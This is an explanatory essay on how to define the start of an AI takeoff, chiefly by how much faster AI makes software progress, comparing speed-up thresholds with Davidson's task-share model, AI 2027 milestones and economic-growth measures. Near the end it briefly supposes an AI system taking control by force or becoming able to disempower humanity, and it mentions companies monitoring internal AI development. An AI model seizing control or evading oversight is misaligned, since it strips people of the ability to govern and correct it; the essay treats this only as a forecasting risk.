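# Takeoff thresholds defined by the speed-up of AI software progress

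## Software progress and AI that helps to build AI

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI progress becomes much faster because AI does much of the work of improving AI. People who expect a takeoff disagree about how to recognise its start. Some forecasters and AI companies say it starts once AI's own contribution makes AI software improve some number of times faster than before, for example 2.5 times. People could in principle measure this speed-up inside an AI company, without waiting for a dramatic event or agreeing on what counts as a human-level machine.

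### Computing power and software

AI systems get better because their developers use more computing power ("compute") or find better ways of using the compute they have. Compute grows when companies spend more on chips and when new chips do more calculations per dollar. More compute can greatly improve AI systems by itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that was basically a scaled-up version of its predecessor, GPT-2. GPT-3 could write working computer code, while GPT-2 mostly produced nonsense.

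Software here means everything apart from the hardware. It includes the structure of the AI model, the algorithm that trains it, the methods for getting good training data, and the "scaffolding" of tools and instructions that turns a language model into an agent, a system that can work through a long task by itself. Software progress is any improvement in these that gives more capability from the same computing power.

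In a 2023 study of takeoff speeds for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson combined hardware and software into a single measure called effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Suppose a developer has 4 times as much computing power as a year ago, and new training methods achieve the same results with a third of the computation. The software is 3 times as efficient, so effective compute has grown by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12. The developer can now train a model that would have required 12 times last year's computing power with last year's methods.

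Davidson also split the hardware side in two, into the money a developer spends and the computation each dollar buys. Because the quantities multiply, their growth rates (written g) add:

g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(computation per dollar) + g(spending)

If software starts improving twice as fast and the other two terms stay the same, effective compute grows faster, but less than twice as fast. Anyone who quotes a speed-up factor (the current rate of progress divided by an earlier baseline rate) therefore has to say which kind of progress it describes.

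The formula simplifies how software progress works. Some software gains are efficiency gains, which give the same performance for less computation. Others let a model do something new, and those are hard to quantify. For example, nobody has a good way to measure how much software progress OpenAI made when it turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT, mainly by training it to hold a useful conversation. The two factors are also not fully independent, because some of what looks like better software pays off only when compute grows too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains in big training runs and fairly small gains in small ones.

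### What AI research consists of

Building a leading model involves a lot of work that an outsider wouldn't picture as research. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, sorts more than sixty tasks into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. A proposal for a better training method passes through most of these phases. Someone has the idea, someone writes the code, and the team tries it in small experiments and works out whether any apparent gain is real. Methods that pass go into a main training run, which can last three months or more. A failure at any step can hold up everything else, as OpenAI noted in *Research acceleration* (September 2026).

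AI systems now do most of the code-writing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code its staff merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. But that figure measures only the quantity of code, and code is only one of the ingredients of software progress.

In November 2026, a second *Research acceleration* report from OpenAI (2026) estimated how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help, and the rates varied widely by type of task. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives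 figures from the same study for broader categories: 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. All these rates depend partly on which tasks researchers choose to give the agents.

People still make most of the decisions about what to try. By OpenAI's count, high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. The ideas behind the company's recent models have also come mostly from people, though this may be starting to change. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the researchers in charge of pretraining (the first, large-scale stage of training) credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said that the main idea was human but began to work well only after Codex suggested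 a change (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026).

Anthropic has tried to test models' research judgment directly. Its staff collected 129 moments from work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. They showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the human had proposed the better step. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64 per cent. These results don't show that the models match researchers, because the sample consists of human mistakes. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time.

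Anthropic argues that the remaining gap matters less than one might think, because most progress is incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If so, AI that never learns to choose good problems could still speed up progress a great deal. But Anthropic also reports that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing so much code, so progress may speed up less than coding does.

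### The feedback loop

Better AI systems can do more research tasks and do them faster, which has much the same effect as adding researchers. The larger research workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. A software improvement can contribute to this loop by reducing the compute each copy of an AI system needs, so that the same chips run more copies, or by making each copy a better researcher.

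The AI workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has the computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks with an eight-hour limit, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier AI companies employ. The team allows for a tenfold error either way.

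This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that AI systems as good as expert researchers will cost about as much to run as today's systems. They may cost more, at least at first. Forethought considers the case where an AI system has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. Costs would presumably fall after that, so high initial costs are more likely to delay a huge AI workforce than to prevent one.

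Hardware already has a loop of this kind, since engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips, and AI now helps with that too. But a better chip design is of no use until a factory has made the chips and a data centre has installed them, which takes years. A better training method or a more efficient way to run a model needs no factory, and the improved system can return to research almost at once. This is the main reason to expect the software loop to run faster than the hardware one.

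The software loop has its own delays, starting with the time it takes to train new models. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, called experiment compute, and a large number of automated researchers would have to share whatever the company owns. Good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and some tasks may remain hard to automate for a long time. So a much larger workforce would not necessarily speed up software progress by the same factor.

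### From a sudden jump to a measurable rate

Alan Turing wrote in 1951 about machines surpassing human thought. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good described machines that would design still better machines, which he called an "intelligence explosion". People long used "takeoff" loosely for the sudden jump that might follow.

To forecast takeoff, people had to define when it begins and ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, measured it from human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. Davidson, in the study for Open Philanthropy, thought the more important period came earlier, when AI was still below human level but already having a huge impact. The study therefore measured takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, which Davidson acknowledged was a fairly arbitrary start.

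The *Takeoff Forecast* for AI 2027, a widely read scenario from April 2025, gives the rate of progress a bigger role. It sets out a series of milestones that ends in superintelligence. For each gap between milestones, it estimates how long humans alone would take to cross it by improving software, and then how much AI would speed up the work. If humans alone would need ten years and AI made progress ten times faster throughout, the gap would take one year. A fast takeoff in this kind of forecast comes almost entirely from the speed-up factor.

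Takeoff thresholds can also be defined by the speed-up itself, since milestones may pass unnoticed. According to *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from February 2026, the automation of AI research is unlikely to happen as one recognisable event, and most of it will take place out of public view. Epoch AI points out that an intelligence explosion could, on some definitions, start well before AI research is fully automated, because AI would already be helping substantially. Extrapolating a trend in effective compute does not solve the problem of identifying milestones, because nobody knows how much effective compute it takes to match a top researcher.

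AI progress can speed up gradually, and outsiders have begun to estimate by how much. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That figure describes overall progress, which a company could also speed up by buying chips faster. Some definitions of takeoff use software progress instead because it is closer to what AI contributes. But software progress is harder to observe, and it is not a pure measure of AI's help because hiring more researchers can also speed it up.

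### Speed, autonomy and acceleration

It is easy to mix up a speed-up threshold with two other ideas that come up in the same discussions.

Recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense, means AI helping to build better AI, which then helps more. OpenAI uses the term in roughly this way, to mean AI speeding up the development of future AI. Anthropic uses it more strictly, to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. By OpenAI's definition the process is already under way, while Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had not yet reached that point. Two people can therefore agree on everything happening inside the companies and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

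A speed-up threshold doesn't specify whether humans or AI do the work. Human researchers with very good AI tools could pass a threshold of 2.5 times while still choosing every experiment themselves. Conversely, an AI system could build its successor without human help but take as long as a human team would have. That would be recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's sense, even though progress would be no faster.

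A software intelligence explosion is self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through software alone, while computing power stays fixed. Forethought illustrates the acceleration with a toy model in which AI researchers write papers, and enough papers double the number of researchers that the same chips can run. Each researcher writes one paper a month. The model starts with one researcher, and the first doubling takes two papers, so it takes two months. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the 18. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, two researchers finish them in a month and a half, and if the pattern holds, each later doubling is quicker than the last. Economists summarize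 the difference in a single number, the returns to software research.

Software progress can be very fast for a while even if each doubling takes longer than the last. In one of Forethought's examples, software doubles in a month when AI research first becomes fully automatic, compared with about six months before, and each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the previous one. Software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. Under a 2.5-times threshold, takeoff would begin on the first day, when software progress is six times as fast as before. By the fourth doubling, which takes 74 days, the speed-up factor would have fallen to just under 2.5. By this threshold, a takeoff would have occurred without a software intelligence explosion.

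Measured speed-ups are also hard to interpret because companies keep buying chips and hiring people. A company could measure software progress at 2.5 times the old rate in a year when its experiment compute had also grown a great deal. It could not tell from that measurement alone whether progress would keep accelerating, or even continue at the same pace, if the supply of new chips stopped.

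## What "software progress at least 2.5 times faster" means

A company passes a 2.5-times threshold when its software efficiency grows at least 2.5 times as fast as a baseline rate, and AI is the cause of the speed-up. With g for a growth rate, as before, the numerical part is:

g(software now) ÷ g(software at baseline) ≥ 2.5

The number 2.5 is only an example, and forecasters don't treat it as a standard threshold. Anthropic, for instance, uses a factor of 2. The AI safety researchers Greenblatt and Mallen also give a figure of about 2.5, but it describes how much research depends on compute, not when a takeoff begins. They guess that researchers at AI companies would work about 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the computing power.

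### Growth rates and yearly multiples

Because software gains compound, "2.5 times faster" is easy to miscalculate. Suppose software efficiency has been tripling every year. A company that moves 2.5 times as fast fits two and a half years of that progress into one year. Two years of tripling give 3 × 3 = 9, and another half year multiplies this by the square root of 3, about 1.73, so the company's software has to become 3^2.5 ≈ 15.6 times as efficient in a year.

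Software whose efficiency triples every year doubles in efficiency every 7.6 months, and at 2.5 times the speed it doubles every three months. Multiplying the yearly factor of 3 by 2.5 understates this threshold. A company whose software became 7.5 times as efficient in a year would have sped up by a factor of only about 1.8, because the speed-up is the ratio of the logarithms of the two yearly multiples: ln 7.5 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.01 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.8.

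The same thing happens with real data. METR estimates each model's "time horizon", which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete about half the time. *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR first found that time horizons doubled every seven months, and later that they doubled about every three and a half months for recent models. The growth rate had therefore doubled, but it looks like a threefold speed-up in yearly multiples, which went from about 3.3 to about 10.

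### The five choices

Two people can agree on the figure of 2.5 and still disagree about whether a company has reached it, because the answer also depends on the quantity measured, the baseline, how much of the speed-up must come from AI, how long it must last, and whose progress counts.

The definition measures software efficiency. A forecaster could instead track how much research work a fixed stock of chips can produce. Greenblatt and Mallen guess that each doubling of training efficiency multiplies this research work by 2^1.1, or about 2.1. Using this measure would not change the speed-up factor, because the exponent of 1.1 raises the current and baseline growth rates by the same proportion.

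Benchmark scores are a riskier substitute because they include the effect of extra compute and may not reflect performance on real work. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they are a very poor guide to it. According to Naam, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's benchmark trend would predict. If Naam is right, a company could reach the threshold on benchmarks well before it reached it on the work that matters for a takeoff.

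The baseline can be either the company's past rate of software progress or an estimate of what its rate would be today without AI. These differ because companies grow. Suppose a company's software improves 2.5 times as fast as it did three years ago, but extra staff and chips would have made progress 1.25 times as fast even without AI. Measured against the rate without AI, the speed-up is only 2.5 ÷ 1.25 = 2. Only this second baseline isolates AI's contribution, but it is harder to establish because nobody can observe the same company without AI.

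The baseline also determines how much progress the threshold requires. If software efficiency previously grew 4-fold a year, the top of Greenblatt and Mallen's estimate, the company needs a 32-fold gain in a year to meet the threshold. With a baseline of 3-fold a year, it needs about half that.

The requirement that AI be the cause excludes some real accelerations. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability. It attributed the change to reasoning models, a new kind of model that works through a problem at length before answering. These models could have sped up progress even if people had done all the research behind them.

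In practice AI will usually be one cause among several. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Suppose another company reached exactly 2.5 times its baseline and AI's share was the same. AI would account for 1.2 of the extra 1.5, enough by itself to bring the company to 2.2 times the baseline. The company would meet the threshold if AI only has to be the main cause, but not if AI has to supply the whole factor of 2.5. Estimates of AI's share also rely heavily on judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence its evaluators saw had several plausible interpretations.

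### Hard cases

The remaining choices, about duration and about whose progress counts, are easier to see in cases where the answer is unclear.

Suppose a company's software progress runs at 2.5 times its normal speed for three months, then returns to normal for the next nine. If software normally improves threefold in a year, it would normally improve by about a third in three months, but during the burst it roughly doubles. The average speed-up over the whole year is only about 1.4 times, so the company meets the 2.5 threshold if progress is averaged over three months but not if it is averaged over twelve.

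The shorter period, three months, is hard to trust because a single training run can last that long, so the data may reflect only one release. This problem arose in spring 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos, a model with dramatic hacking abilities, followed two months later. Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this could be the start of an acceleration but that it was too early to tell.

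Twelve-month averages, by contrast, are slow to register a speed-up. If a company suddenly moves to 2.5 times its old speed and stays there, the average takes a full year to reach 2.5 times, and by then the company's software is 15.6 times as efficient as when the speed-up began. A six-month average might be a reasonable compromise. None of these versions requires the speed-up to keep growing.

One company may progress faster than the field as a whole. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic's benchmark scores fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

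The leading company's progress is a better sign of a takeoff than the field's average, because the feedback loop runs inside a company and a field-wide average could hide it. A company that is far behind can improve very quickly by copying methods that others have worked out, so its rapid progress is weak evidence of AI's contribution.

The estimated speed-up also depends on which of the company's models the forecaster counts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's estimate rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when METR added recent internal models. An outsider who sees only released models may therefore be late to notice that the threshold has been crossed.

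Models may also improve much faster at coding than at other things, which makes the result depend on how much weight coding gets. Suppose the software needed for a given level of coding ability becomes 15.6 times as efficient in a year, while for every other ability it becomes the usual 3 times as efficient. The speed-up factor is then 2.5 for coding and 1 for the rest. Weighting the two equally gives an average of 1.75, and the company reaches 2.5 only if the other abilities get no weight. METR's estimate for Anthropic has a similar limit, since it covers only well-specified tasks.

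People can also confuse how good models are at coding with how much code a company produces. Anthropic reported that its staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put this figure into several standard economic models and found that coding agents had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Even if Kwa is right, neither number measures the rate of software progress. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that AI can speed up engineering quite a bit before AI progress speeds up much.

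A company that reaches 2.4 doesn't meet the definition, but the practical difference is tiny. At 2.4 times the old speed, a company makes a year's worth of earlier progress in 5 months, and at 2.5 it takes about six days less. No current method can distinguish the two speeds. METR's estimate of 1.9 had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If an estimate of 2.4 had proportionally the same uncertainty, its interval would be about 1.9 to 3.5.

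Something similar has already happened at the twofold threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version of its report, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated from figures in that version that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

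A threshold therefore needs a rule for uncertain cases. The company could treat the threshold as crossed when the best estimate of the speed-up reaches 2.5 or, more cautiously, as soon as it can no longer exclude a speed-up of 2.5. With an interval like METR's, the cautious rule would take effect at a best estimate of about 1.7.

### Is the line arbitrary?

One objection to the 2.5 threshold is that AI's contribution grows continuously, and nothing special happens at that point. Other definitions of takeoff have the same problem. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) describes a gradual transition from human-driven to AI-driven progress. It measures the transition by comparing how much 1 per cent more AI workers would speed up progress with how much 1 per cent more human researchers would. The transition begins when the effect of the AI workers passes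 a tenth of the effect of the humans and ends when it passes nine-tenths, thresholds that Forethought calls arbitrary.

The choice of starting point can also change a forecast. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gives a 25 per cent chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and a 50 per cent chance that it lasts less than three years, if AI reaches human level by 2100. Davidson starts counting when AI can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks in the whole economy, and expects it to be able to do more than 20 per cent of AI research by then. Someone who started counting at 20 per cent of AI research would therefore start earlier, and couldn't simply reuse Davidson's odds.

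I think most of this has to be conceded.

A gradual change can still be large and dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the one a millimetre away, but skiing down would still be dangerous. Mowshowitz similarly says that recursive self-improvement has no single starting moment, but that it is still very useful to talk about a point by which it has clearly begun.

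A threshold is useful to forecasters because it makes their predictions possible to disprove. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research complained that this was too imprecise and proposed counting the prediction as wrong if, at the start of July 2027, AI clearly can't automate AI research or the other kinds of remote work that Anthropic's description implies. Speed-up factors allow the same kind of check. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. That forecast looks too low next to METR's estimate of about 2, and people can make this comparison without agreeing on whether a takeoff has started.

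A forecaster could make the 2.5-times threshold checkable by writing something like this: "By the end of 2027, at least one leading company's software efficiency will have grown, over six months, at least 2.5 times as fast as it would have without AI, in the judgment of an outside evaluator with access to the company's internal data." People could still dispute the evaluator's judgment, but the claim being judged would be clear.

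Thresholds also help with decisions that have to be made in advance. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal, and to be monitoring its internal AI development closely, by the time it reaches its twofold threshold. Such work takes time, so a company that waited for everyone to agree that a takeoff was under way would start too late. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, mentions limits on how much capability may increase per month as one possible restriction on recursive self-improvement. Such a limit needs a specific number, even though the danger doesn't begin at exactly that number.

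These are good reasons to have a line somewhere. They don't show that it belongs at 2.5.

### A higher or lower number

The table shows what different thresholds would require if software efficiency normally triples in a year.

| Speed-up factor | Gain in software efficiency in one year | Time to make a year's worth of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.2-fold | 8 months |
| 2 | 9-fold | 6 months |
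| 2.5 | 15.6-fold | 4.8 months |
| 5 | 243-fold | 2.4 months |
| 10 | about 59,000-fold | 1.2 months |

A lower threshold gives earlier warning but more false alarms. A factor of 1.5 could come from a hiring spree or one good research idea, and it is hard to tell apart from noise. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data, so even a factor of 2 or 2.5 could still be measurement error.

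A threshold of 5 or 10 would leave much less room for doubt and would be closer to what many people mean by an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues describe one as compressing years of advances into months or less. Two years of advances would take almost ten months at 2.5 times the old speed, which only just fits that description, and about ten weeks at 10 times.

But a high threshold leaves little time to react. During the three months it takes to train a new model, a company moving at 10 times its old speed makes as much progress as it used to make in two and a half years. The company might also never reach that speed. Forethought reports estimates that automating software research would at first make progress 2 to 20 times faster, and calls them very speculative. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, AI could take over the research entirely without reaching a threshold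 of 10, or even 2.5.

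## Other ways to mark the start of takeoff

Forecasters have also defined the start of takeoff by how much human work AI can do, by whether a company has built a particular kind of AI system, and by what happens to the economy. People who agree on all the facts can still choose start dates years apart if they use different definitions.

### The share of work AI can do

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, defines takeoff as the period from when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could do remotely or does with the brain, so a plumber's diagnosis of a broken boiler counts. Davidson weights each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. AI could "readily" automate a task if firms could profitably switch to AI with less than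 a year of engineering and reorganisation, and if there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task.

The definition concerns what AI could do, even if firms are slow to use it. Davidson estimated that AI at the starting point could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. World output was about $100 trillion, roughly half of it went to workers, and a fifth of that half is $10 trillion. Estimates of the AI market at the time ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, which suggested that AI could readily automate less than 1 per cent of the work.

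The model treats takeoff as a distance to cover at a certain speed. The distance is the increase in effective training compute needed to get from AI that can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. Davidson guessed that this was 10,000-fold, though anything from 10-fold to 100 million-fold seemed plausible, because there was little evidence to go on. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as big as GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cover the distance, which would make it about 90,000-fold. Comparisons of brain size and ability in humans and animals suggested only about 100-fold.

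With human investment alone, effective compute would grow about threefold a year, and a 10,000-fold increase would take about eight years. A more detailed simulation with more bottlenecks gave 12 years. When Davidson added the work that AI would do on software, chips and the wider economy, the increase took about five years, roughly 2.5 times as fast. This matches the 2.5-times threshold only by coincidence, because the figure is an average over the whole takeoff and includes better chips and higher spending. Once Davidson allowed for uncertainty in all the inputs, the median takeoff lasted about three years.

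The same model connects the share of work to the speed of research. Suppose AI takes over half the tasks in AI research. People can then concentrate on the other half and get twice as much done on each task. AI may also do far more of its half than people ever did, but the human half limits how much this helps, and Davidson guessed that it could add at most another factor of four. Research would therefore go between 2 and 8 times as fast. For any automated share s, the speed-up lies between these limits:

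1 ÷ (1 − s) and 1 ÷ (1 − s)³

A speed-up of 2.5 corresponds to s = 60 per cent at the first limit and about 26 per cent at the second. So someone who accepts the model and knows exactly how much of AI research AI can do could still be unsure whether a company has reached 2.5. The formula also gives only the immediate boost, which fades as good ideas get harder to find.

Davidson chose the admittedly arbitrary 20 per cent because a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, could bring AI to 5 per cent, while at 50 per cent AI might already be transforming the world. Nobody has a good way to measure the share, and the economy keeps adding tasks that did not exist in 2020. The forecast also depends on which tasks are counted. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives a 50 per cent chance of a takeoff shorter than three years, which drops to about 30 per cent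 if takeoff is measured from 20 to 100 per cent of AI research instead of the whole economy.

A more serious problem is that AI could reach 20 per cent without being close to a takeoff. Davidson points out that people may have automated more than 80 per cent of the cognitive work done in 1700, when most people farmed, with methods that brought them no closer to automating the rest. AI could similarly take over a fifth of today's work with fairly simple methods and then need decades for the remainder. That would feel like ordinary technological progress, and the 20 per cent threshold would have marked the start of takeoff much too early.

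Still, the measure has an advantage over a rate of software progress because it covers the whole economy and gives economists a quantity they can put into their models of growth and wages.

### Capability milestones

AI 2027 measures takeoff from the arrival of a superhuman coder. The forecast, by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, gives each of its four milestones a "progress multiplier", which is how many times faster a company makes software progress than it would without AI.

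| Milestone | What the AI system can do | Progress multiplier | Time to the next milestone if only humans did the research (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best coder's work in AI research, faster and cheaply | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap at all |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best AI researcher's whole job, faster and cheaply | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 | 95 years |
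| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 | |

With these multipliers, more than a century of human research fits into about one year. The length of the last gap is very uncertain, with an 80 per cent interval of 2.4 years to a million years.

"Faster and cheaply" means that the company can use 5 per cent of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best researcher. "Vastly better" means, roughly, that the AI system is twice as far above the best researcher as the best researcher is above the company's median one.

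The multipliers are much less exact than the definitions. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that coding would become about 100 times faster, while experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to decide what to try. They guessed how much the company would gain from giving all its chips to the most urgent project (1.5 to 3 times), from smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times) and from fewer wasted ones (1.2 to 2 times), along with some smaller effects. They combined these guesses to get a multiplier of 5.8, and settled on 5.

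The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which seemed too high to Kokotajlo and Lifland, so they turned to small informal surveys. One calculation starts with researchers who work 30 times as fast. Because the company has no more chips than before, each researcher has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of work. They estimated that this would cut progress per hour of work to 22 per cent, making the speed-up about 7. They multiplied this by 3 for the larger number of researchers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best, then roughly halved the result because copies of one AI system share the same blind spots. This gave 26. Another calculation, based on a survey of five people from leading AI companies, gave 24. They extrapolated beyond the range of human researchers to reach 250 and 2,000.

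On these numbers, a company would pass a 2.5-times threshold before it had even a superhuman coder. But if experiment compute limits progress more than Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed, a company could have a superhuman coder and still fall short of the threshold.

The best argument for milestones is that they specify what kind of AI system exists. A speed-up threshold can be met whether people or AI do the work, and the two cases call for different precautions. A company with a superhuman AI researcher no longer needs human researchers, whatever its rate of progress.

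The main weakness of milestones is that they can pass unnoticed. A strict test would require a company to dismiss its human staff and see whether the work slowed down, which no company is likely to do just for a test.

Eight months after AI 2027, the same group replaced its forecast with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which changed the definitions. The main coding milestone is now the automated coder, which only has to replace a company's human coders without slowing the project below the pace they would manage without AI. The new model also separates coding from "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. A superhuman AI researcher now has to be an automated coder with research taste equal to that of the best human researcher. Neither milestone requires the 30-fold speed or 30-fold numbers of the earlier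 definitions.

The name therefore describes an easier target than it did in April 2025, so forecasts from before and after the change are not directly comparable. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) informally describe the newer version as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They now expect this in 2027.

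The December model added a milestone before superintelligence, called top-human-expert-dominating AI. Such a system could fully automate 95 per cent of remote jobs in the United States if it had three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. This brings the milestones closer to Davidson's approach, because the new one is based on the share of work AI can automate.

The AI Futures Project also became less confident of a fast takeoff. With Lifland's settings, the new model gave a 26 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year. Its forecast for the superhuman coder was three to five years later than the old model's. About two of the five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then. The old model had treated a lasting doubling of research productivity as a lasting doubling of software's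 growth rate, which left out the fact that further improvements get harder to find.

Some critics doubt that the later milestones would quickly follow the earlier ones. The essay *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that AI systems confined to data centres and largely cut off from the rest of the economy will not work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease. The AI Futures Project itself describes its step from research ability to general ability as very rough. If the critics are right, a superhuman AI researcher would mark the start of a takeoff in AI research, but other fields might not follow for some time.

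### Effects on the world

In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson distinguishes a takeoff in AI's capabilities from a takeoff in its impact, and thinks the second is probably more important but harder to forecast. Bostrom had called takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. However, AI Impacts notes that people are generally vague about what has to happen for takeoff to have occurred. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

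*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example of a takeoff that barely counts as slow. Suppose AI can do everything people do, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Human output is 1, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which raises the total from 2 to 4. Over the four years before that, AI output grew from 1/81 to 1, so the total rose from about 1 to 2. With a little growth in human output, it would have fully doubled.

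If AI output instead quadruples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 0.5 to 2, taking the total from 1.5 to 3. The total had grown by only about half over the previous four years, so the takeoff is fast. At the end of 2025, the revenue of the leading AI companies was growing about 4.1-fold a year, according to the AI Futures Project, though revenue differs from output and may not keep growing this fast.

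A fast takeoff in this sense would be a sharper break than the Industrial Revolution. According to figures in the *Takeoff speeds report*, world output doubled in the 83 years to 1870 and then doubled again 2.5 times as fast, in the next 33 years or so. No doubling since the year 1100 came more than three times as fast as the one before. There may have been a bigger jump around the beginning of agriculture.

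Christiano's test sorts takeoffs into slow and fast but doesn't mark when one begins. Under Davidson's definition, takeoff starts when world output grows by 5 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent recently, and ends when growth reaches 20 per cent. Growth due to recovery from a war or disaster doesn't count. A great advantage of this measure is that governments publish the figures, so nobody has to trust an AI company or get access to its data.

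But the economy may react late, because factories, houses and machines limit output however much thinking AI can do. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI workers, without extra machines or buildings, would raise world output only about sixfold but make computer chip research about 100 times faster. Regulation could also hold back AI's economic effect until an AI system took control by force. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gave a 15 per cent chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when an AI system first became able to disempower humanity.

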